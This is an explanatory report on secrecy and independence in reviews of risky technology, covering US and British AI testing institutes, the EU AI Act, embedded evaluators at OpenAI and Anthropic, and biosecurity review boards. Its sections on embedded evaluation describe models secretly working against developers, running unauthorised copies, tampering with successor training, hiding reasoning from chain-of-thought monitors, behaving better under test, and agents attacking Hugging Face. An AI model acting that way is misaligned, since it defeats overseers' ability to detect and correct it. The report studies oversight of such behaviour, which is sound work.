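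In the Anthropic case, according to Transformer, the institute appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and the institute's director was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But the tests seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer does not say what the tests found, so it is impossible to know whether the advisers ignored a warning or a reassurance.

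These events change what a developer risks by cooperating. A company that hands over a model without safeguards gives evidence to a government that can block the model under export-control law. The company might cooperate more closely to stay on good terms with officials, or it might share less. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply.

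### The end of the institute's public reports

Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the institute in June to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The sources said that testing continued internally and that White House officials had also told the institute to take down its May announcement. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement without explanation.

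The halt in publication is well established. Members of Congress began asking about it in August, and the Associated Press reported on November 8 that the institute had still not resumed publication. The details of who ordered the halt and why are less certain because they come from anonymous officials. The stated reason also weakened in August, when a White House official confirmed that the framework required by the order was final, which should have removed much of the need for a pause.

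The institute also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. The Wall Street Journal's sources said some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. In the autumn the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

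Two reports then suggested that the White House was taking more direct control. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story in which the news site The Information, citing a White House official, said that three senior members of the institute would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. All the sources are anonymous, and the accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

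Some people think the change could help, because an institute closer to the president might get more attention and money. They can point to the Anthropic case, since careful tests are of little use if decision-makers ignore them. Critics fear that officials will alter or soften findings to please the industry. The institute could brief the White House as often as it liked without taking orders from it, so the benefit does not depend on the control that worries critics.

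CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six AI companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role this leaves for government testing. One answer is that a government tester can use classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work and does not depend on the developer for payment.

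### The lawsuit over the framework

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies for the framework, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the reviews. Allen (2026) announced the case in September in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On October 30 the government replied that it would release nothing. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and considered every page exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

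The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal communications. The exemption for classified information may well apply to parts of the document. The one for privileged communications fits a finished framework poorly, because the privilege mainly protects the advice and drafts that come before a decision. The administration had planned to discuss the framework with companies at a meeting, so people outside the government may already know much of its content.

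A White House spokesperson had earlier argued that the evaluations involve legitimate secrets. But the spokesperson also said that just because materials are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Not wanting to publicize unclassified material is a much weaker reason for secrecy than the danger of helping an attacker.

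### What the British institute publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute also has no direct regulatory powers, so it relies on developers to cooperate. It has far more money than the American institute and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press puts the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain. Transformer counts $15 million for the American institute, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and says the British one has almost six times as much, which implies just under $90 million. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the American institute's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, about a quarter of Britain's.

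The British institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a public report can contain. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected partners, so they could strengthen their defenses before wider release. The institute published its findings on the model's hacking ability the same month. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

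The institute also noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. The test also included only ten attempts. At 95 percent confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent.

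Readers could work that out because the institute gave the number of attempts. They also learned how the model compared with its predecessor. None of this information would help anyone break into a network. Readers could not repeat the test, since few outsiders had access to Mythos, and they still had to trust that the institute had built a realistic network and counted the steps correctly. But they had far more information than readers of NIST's statement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

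A published result does not show what the institute left out or which models a developer declined to submit. Because cooperation is voluntary, the institute has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies it depends on. The vulnerabilities listed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents are some evidence that the institute reports unwelcome findings, at least in private and with time for the developer to respond.

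### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union legally compels developers to cooperate. The AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can order a developer to supply documents. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

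| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | Agreements with developers and Executive Order 14409 | Cooperation by developers | The AI Act |
| Can officials compel access for a test? | No, though they have used export controls to block a model | No | Yes |
| Threshold for closer scrutiny | Classified, for cyber capabilities | None in law | Public, based mainly on computing power |
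| Published results | None from the institute between June and early November 2026 | Some | The Act does not require the Commission to publish its evaluations |

These powers cover some of what a voluntary test misses. The Commission can ask for a company's internal safety documents, and developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can be fined for giving the Commission false information, but it mainly risks its reputation if it misleads the American or British institute.

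But under the Act, developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and evaluations are meant for cases where documents are insufficient or a serious risk has emerged. The British institute may therefore see a cooperative company's model earlier than the Commission does. Legal power is most useful when a company refuses to cooperate, and it does not provide the skilled staff needed to test a model well. Confidentiality rules also bind the Commission and its experts, so European citizens may learn no more about a particular evaluation than Americans do.

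### How much of a test has to stay secret?

Keeping a test secret withholds useful information from attackers and makes it harder for developers to manipulate the results. Attackers could learn from a list of test tasks which weaknesses the government considers most dangerous, which is the kind of attention hazard that Bostrom described. They could also use detailed scores to choose which model to steal or trick. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them, because a low score keeps the model below the threshold and spares the developer extra scrutiny. If the threshold were published, the developer would also know how low the score had to be.

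The EU AI Act's public threshold illustrates the trade-off. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can tell whether their models exceed this threshold, and outsiders can estimate it. But the amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, and a company could train a model just below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, which reduces the incentive to do this.

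Jake Taylor, who is credited with establishing the US institute, wants safety benchmarks to be "public and interpretable". In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he argues that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to check them, and that public, standardized testing tools would narrow the gap. He now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, and may have a commercial interest in such tools. Public tests would let universities and rival companies find errors that a closed group of officials might miss. But public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the scores then mean little. Testers can partly avoid this by publishing the method and some sample tasks while keeping the other tasks secret and replacing them regularly.

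Critics have mostly asked for explanations of policy and decisions, not for the test questions. The five senators requested an unclassified explanation of the government's policy, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models, because nobody could predict when Washington might cut off an American one. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence should be explained in public.

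Publishing the criteria for trusted partners, the legal authority for the reviews and the number of models tested would do little to help a hacker. Naming the partners is riskier, since a thief might look for the one with the weakest security. The government could instead publish how many partners there are and which industries they come from. For finished tests, it could report the number of attempts, the success rate and the main limitations, as the British institute did for Mythos.

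## What do outside evaluators see inside AI companies?

Government institutes usually test a model that is nearly ready for release. Some private evaluators now also examine how the company trained the model, how its staff use the model before release, and whether the company's arguments that the model is safe are sound. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company, with access to internal systems, documents or staff. One outside review has led a company to correct its account of its training. But the companies still decide what evaluators may see, whom they may question and how much of the evidence they can publish.

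### Why the finished model is not enough

OpenAI has let outside groups test its models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why a test of the final version can miss the worst problems.

Some of the harm could happen inside the company long before release, such as a model running copies of itself without permission or tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

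Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But a July 2026 incident supported the conclusion. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Apollo points out that the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

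The best-documented example of this deeper kind of review began in August 2025, when Anthropic gave a draft report to a small team at METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. The report assessed the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

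According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the report's full text, a draft critique by Anthropic's internal reviewers, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behavior, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for instance that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

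Researchers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look for bad intentions. This is less useful if training has taught the model to keep such intentions out of its writing. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider with only the finished model could hardly have discovered this, because the evidence concerned how Anthropic had trained the model.

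METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR finished, it had interviewed only one employee and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence. If one in ten relevant employees knew something that contradicted the company, interviewing one at random would miss it 90 percent of the time, and volunteers are not a random sample.

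METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident about some of the reasons. In particular, Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything incriminating. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. Its review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, after Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's objections.

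### What METR said about the redactions

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the company's redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any cuts affected METR's disagreements with the report.

The cuts were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic cited the danger of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR agreed that the missing passages fit those reasons and said that some of the details would plausibly help competitors.

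METR found that the only redactions that mattered to its assessment were those about how much more capable each model was than the last. It recommended that Anthropic summarize them, and the public version now describes the kind of information METR received. Anthropic marked every cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers knew where text was missing and had outside confirmation that the rest was intact. The 2023 intelligence report on COVID-19 did not show readers where text was missing or give them outside confirmation that the rest was intact.

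METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, though METR says the company changed nothing. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing used for each model. Anthropic (2025) called the report an early pilot and noted that the company's safety policy did not yet depend on the result, so the stakes were low. A company may share less when an unfavorable review would delay a product.

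Anthropic continued the practice with stronger models. METR (2026) again had the full text when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and a footnote marked each of the five redactions. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions for a review of a different report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

### The promises of September 2026

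METR had reviewed Anthropic's documents mostly from outside the company. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for his company that day.

"Employee-level" and Altman's phrase "employee-like" are both imprecise, since a new salesperson and a senior researcher see very different things. In October, METR suggested a more useful standard, under which an evaluator would ideally have the access to code and infrastructure, including training code, that an employee studying similar questions would typically have.

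OpenAI and Anthropic also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed on September 29. OpenAI says the accord commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This promise is weaker than Altman's, because a company can commission such an assessment without giving the assessor access close to an employee's.

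Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, to do the evaluation. It pays Accenture for this work and also has other business with the firm. The fee creates a familiar conflict of interest, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. The other business may matter more, because an evaluator that upset its client could lose work worth more than the evaluation.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

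On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, which it calls embedded assessors. The table draws on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and on Transluce's announcement.

| Assessor | Main question | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
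| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings show about problems during training? | OpenAI's internal models and systems |
| METR | What bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run did the company miss? | Saved versions of the model, records of its behavior and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior? | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

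In the broadest of these evaluations, six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo's access to OpenAI covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. If Apollo finds no attempts at sabotage, it can vouch only for the models and periods it examined.

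METR's assessment covers only one run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, which gives it some independence. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

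Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff may read the models' raw chains of thought and run some of their own tests. They can also request more material during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to provide it, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

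Goodfire has a different kind of agreement, under which its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may make the models safer, but the public should not count its help as an independent check on OpenAI.

### What employees can tell an assessor

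Employees often know which records are incomplete and which rules everyone ignores. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee is unlikely to raise a complaint about her manager under those terms.

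Apollo also agreed not to publish what it learns in a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for Apollo's rule, because an engineer may be wrong about another team's work, and an offhand remark should not appear in print as a fact about the company. But METR's 2025 interviews used employees to check the company's statements, and Apollo's rule reverses this by having the company check what employees say. The rule does the least harm when a remark leads to a document, because Apollo can then confirm the remark without OpenAI's help, and the most when the only evidence is what several people saw or were told. A request for attestation could also help managers guess who had talked.

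### Does OpenAI have a veto?

Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of the investigation. Whether this amounts to a veto depends on the decision.

OpenAI largely controls the access that Transluce and Apollo get. It must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and it may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It can refuse Transluce's requests for more material. It can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.

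OpenAI cannot make the outside assessors Transluce and Apollo turn a critical conclusion into a favorable one. Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Both assessors can tell readers when restrictions affected their conclusions. OpenAI could still leave readers with a criticism and little of the evidence for it, and a company could then dismiss the criticism as unsupported.

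The right to explain these limits is valuable. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, agreed to publish only a broad summary when each sent a researcher into OpenAI in summer 2026, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

One of Transluce's restrictions comes closer to a veto on findings. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The main argument for embedding evaluators is that a model can do harm before release, so this rule hides some of the results that matter most. Transluce apparently could not even say publicly whether the internal model behaved better or worse than the released one.

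Transluce will still give its complete findings, including those results, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce must first take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to executives and the committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee is meant to be independent of management, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. Transluce describes no further appeal to anyone outside the company.

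OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and responsible disclosure periods. A cooling-off period generally makes someone wait before taking a job that would create a conflict. Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry an embedded researcher could take their secrets to a rival. A responsible disclosure period delays publication so that the company can fix a weakness first. DNA companies similarly got time to repair their screening software before Microsoft's researchers published. Such a delay is easiest to justify when it has an end date and someone is working on the repair.

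### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the program falls well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

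Access to messages would help because people write more candidly to colleagues than in documents prepared for an assessor. A company may write in a safety report that its staff reviewed every warning, while their messages show that they were two weeks behind. OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to share every message, since they presumably include personal matters and trade secrets unrelated to safety. But it could let assessors search the channels used by the teams they are assessing.

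OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

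Ahmad may well be right, since ordinary outside testers do not get training records or raw chains of thought. But that does not make the access employee-like, and Transluce says its own is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but thinks the commitment remains unmet. He notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the White House accord and omits Altman's pledge, and he takes this as a sign that the company is retreating to the weaker promise. The details of the follow-up with Transluce are not yet settled, but it will be an early test of whether he is right.

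### The October dismissals

Assessors also depend on employees who feel free to answer honestly. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. Six weeks later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and Apollo.

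Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They say they acted within the company's working norms at the time, when it encouraged staff to draw on outside safety organizations, and they deny being the source of a leak to The Information. They also say that the firings, and the way OpenAI communicated them, have left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure where the limits are.

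They are defending their own conduct, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. An employer can have good reason to dismiss someone who breaks a confidentiality rule, but the letter alone cannot show whether any of them broke one, or whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct a month earlier. Whoever is right, an employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute she doesn't fully understand will probably be more careful with an outside assessor, even one whom OpenAI has told her to help.

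In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is a little too strong, because victims can also disclose incidents, as Hugging Face did with the July attack. It is closer to the truth for incidents that never leave the company. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) sees the firings as evidence against relying on companies to regulate themselves. Koch has a professional interest because he helps AI whistleblowers, but his concern applies directly to the accord. An auditor hired under it will also need employees who are willing to talk.

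Governments can also seek information through lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. A state that sues can ask a judge to order the release of documents, which none of the four assessors can do.

### Who pays

METR refused payment for its review of the Hugging Face incident. Transluce is not accepting money from OpenAI for its pilot either, although OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and workspace. These benefits are modest, and an assessor could hardly work on OpenAI's secure systems without them.

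According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence. But OpenAI could make another offer, which would give Goodfire's owners a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Refusing fees also limits how many people an evaluator can send into a wealthy company and for how long, because donors must then pay for its time there. A consulting firm like Accenture can assign a large team because its client pays for one.

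Even an unpaid assessor can lose access to unreleased models and training records. That access is rare and valuable for research, and the company can decide not to renew it. Transluce expects to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but it will be writing its first report while the terms of that assessment are still unsettled.

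## Who chooses the reviewers and handles their conflicts of interest?

OpenAI must approve every member of the team that Transluce sends, and Anthropic picked Accenture, which it also pays for other work. In other reviews, a government department, the reviewers themselves or the parties to a dispute make the choice. Each method reduces some kinds of bias but can introduce others. Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to address the remaining bias, but the people who understand a secret hazard best have often created, funded or studied it.

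### Five ways to choose

| Who chooses | Example | Bias it invites | Bias it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder | OpenAI and its assessors | Leniency, from reviewers who hope to return | Errors by people who don't know the subject |
| A government sponsor | NSABB | Deference to the agency's policies | Influence of the laboratory or company under review |
| The reviewers themselves | JASON | Blind spots that members share | Packing of the group by a sponsor |
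| A separate appointing body | The National Academies | A preference for eminent people with many ties | The sponsor's wish for a particular answer |
| Opposing sides | The 9/11 Commission | Deadlock, or wording that members trade | Omission of facts that hurt one side |

A government sponsor may have paid for the research under review, even though it has no share in a company's profits. In mid-2016, during a moratorium on funding some risky virus research, a committee of NIH scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments in Wuhan. The members were competent to judge the science, but they worked for the agency funding it. They privately raised concerns but let the work go ahead, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

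The National Academies, which assemble expert committees at the request of US agencies, are a partial remedy. By law they must publish the names and short biographies of proposed members, invite public comment, and disclose any conflict they consider unavoidable, but the agency still pays for the study and frames the question. Bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would go further and create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk life-science research, as GAO reported, but someone would still have to appoint the board.

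The president and congressional leaders chose five Republicans and five Democrats for the 9/11 Commission, who read secret files and agreed on one report. President Bush's first choice as chair, Henry Kissinger, stepped down within weeks under pressure to disclose the clients of his consulting firm. Balancing a panel this way requires two identifiable sides that can both find qualified people and get them access, and a dispute between a few virologists and everyone else doesn't split as clearly into two such sides.

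### The rules for US advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders that advise the executive branch, including NSABB. It requires a committee's membership as a whole to be fairly balanced in points of view and suited to the committee's work, but doesn't specify which points of view count.

An agency can balance a board by reserving seats for different groups. The National Biodefense Science Board advises the health department on biological and other threats. Four of its 13 voting members represent drug, biotechnology and device companies, and four represent universities, according to *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* from ASPR, the department's preparedness office. The other five include a practicing health professional and a consumer representative. The industry members know how to make vaccines, but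 their companies may hope to sell them to the government.

Members of both boards serve as special government employees, a legal category for temporary or part-time staff. They must disclose their finances to ethics officials, though the public generally cannot see the forms. A criminal law bars them from working on a particular matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or employer. Members with such a conflict usually recuse themselves, sitting out the discussion and the vote.

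The official who appointed a member can waive the ban by certifying in writing that the government's need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone may request a copy of the waiver. This keeps rare experts available, but the official who chose the member also judges how serious her conflict is. A standing exemption lets members advise on general policies if those policies affect their employers only as part of a larger group. A flu researcher could therefore help write rules for all flu laboratories, but would have to recuse herself from a decision on her own university's grant.

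These rules deal mainly with money and close relationships. A scientist who has argued for 20 years that a type of experiment is safe has no financial conflict, even if a finding that it is dangerous would embarrass her. Some universities consider more than money. Stanford University's *APB Conflict of Interest Guidelines* (2024), for example, require members of a biosafety panel to disclose whether they are personal or professional adversaries of the investigators.

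According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board's meetings are open unless the health secretary closes them by citing a specific legal exemption, such as the one for classified information. If a meeting is closed, an annual report must list the members and meeting dates and summarize the board's recommendations, so the public can still learn who advised the government. But the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which sets these rules, does not cover committees that the CIA sets up or groups made up entirely of federal employees, so a department can avoid the rules by assigning a review to its own officials.

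### How NSABB shrank

The act regulates who sits on a committee more than whether an agency uses it. After the H5N1 dispute, NIH convened NSABB once more, in November 2012, and then left it idle for almost two years. On July 13, 2014, the board's executive director told its last 11 founding members by email that NIH had approved their replacements. They were nearly half of the 23 voting members.

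NIH called this routine rotation and said it had already extended the members' terms several times, according to CIDRAP's *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*. Relman, one of the 11, had "some suspicion" that the change was related to positions members had taken, but no objective evidence. Keim, who was also departing, rejected that idea and thought NIH had fallen behind in rotating members. Still, he regretted losing so many experienced people just after several safety lapses at federal laboratories. In CIDRAP's *NSABB chief says boards idling due slow fed policy work*, the chairman, Samuel Stanley, also denied that anyone had lost a seat because of their views.

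The list of departures supports Keim and Stanley's account. Relman and Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, lost their seats, but so did Imperiale, who had favored publishing both papers. All 11 departing members had served since 2005, though their terms were originally four years.

The board's long inactivity is harder to defend, because an agency can sideline a board's critics by not convening it, without having to dismiss them. Reuters (2014) reported that the charter required two meetings a year, and NIH said only that it had not needed the board. Osterholm said NIH had also canceled three telephone meetings on how to weigh the risks and benefits of such experiments, each at the last minute and without giving a reason.

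By September 2026 NIH listed five voting members for the board, out of a possible 25. The last meeting listed was in November 2024. The charter on NIH's website dated from April 2024 and was due to expire after two years unless renewed, and it is unclear whether it was. A majority of appointed members is a quorum, so three people could now conduct the board's business. Federal law requires the board to exist, but an NIH employee must approve each meeting and its agenda. This arrangement led to Osterholm's complaint in 2012.

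Other advisers have lost their positions more abruptly. On April 24, 2026, the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. The health department ended 75 of 273 advisory committees in 2025, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen. Courts sometimes intervene, as in March 2026, when a federal judge suspended the health secretary's new appointments to a vaccine panel because he had not followed proper procedure, according to NTD's *National Science Board Members Removed, Says Top Democrat*.

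### The grant panel without names

In December 2017 the health department began a special review of grants for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are germs that researchers have made more transmissible or virulent, and that could probably spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill. The department listed the fields its reviewers should come from, including biosafety, law and ethics, but didn't name the reviewers.

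In early 2019 *Science* reported that the panel had approved two bird-flu projects in the same Wisconsin and Dutch laboratories that set off the 2011 dispute. Officials had not announced the approvals. They soon publicized the projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to the summary in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*.

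Inglesby and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected that February in The Washington Post and later set out their argument in more detail in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020). They pointed out that NIH publishes the rosters of committees that review ordinary grants, even though mistakes there mostly waste money rather than risk a pandemic. Without names, outsiders could not check whether the panel had the required mix of expertise. Inglesby and Lipsitch accepted that full independence might be impractical, but they wanted most of the experts to come from outside the funding agency and its parent and sister agencies. They also wanted the department to publish its risk assessment, including any dissent, before releasing any money.

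The department told *Science* in 2019 that it could not release the reviews because they contained proprietary information and details of the grant competition. That could justify redacting parts of a review, but not keeping the reviewers' names secret. Better arguments for anonymity include protecting reviewers from threats or from lobbying by applicants. Journals keep referees anonymous partly to protect them from lobbying, but readers know who edits the journal and can examine the papers it publishes.

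The panel was stricter than its secrecy might suggest. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* reports that the panel reviewed four projects, accepted two with changes, and found the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two unacceptable as proposed. But four projects is a small sample, and the panel could not reject a project that the funding agency never referred to it.

Outside the process, only NSABB and a few members of Congress knew who was on the review panel. In its 2023 recommendations, NSABB said that NIH referred few projects for review and urged the government to widen the review and make it more transparent, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*.

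The United States Government (2026) issued a policy on July 20 that replaces this system. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, and sends borderline proposals to a single "independent third-party review body". The body must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. This meets much of the 2019 criticism.

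The policy is vaguer about independence. The agencies that fund the research set up the body, and its members include government officials. The policy does not say who appoints them, what counts as a conflict of interest or whether their names must be public, although ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the body as "public-facing". Agencies had until October 18, 2026, to set it up, and there seems to be no public roster yet.

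Researchers first decide whether a proposal needs review and attest to their decision in writing. Each year, the new body may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of the proposals that researchers say don't need review, whereas the old panel depended on referrals. At the maximum rate, a laboratory with three wrongly labeled projects has a 58 percent chance that at least one will be audited. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

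### What a clearance adds

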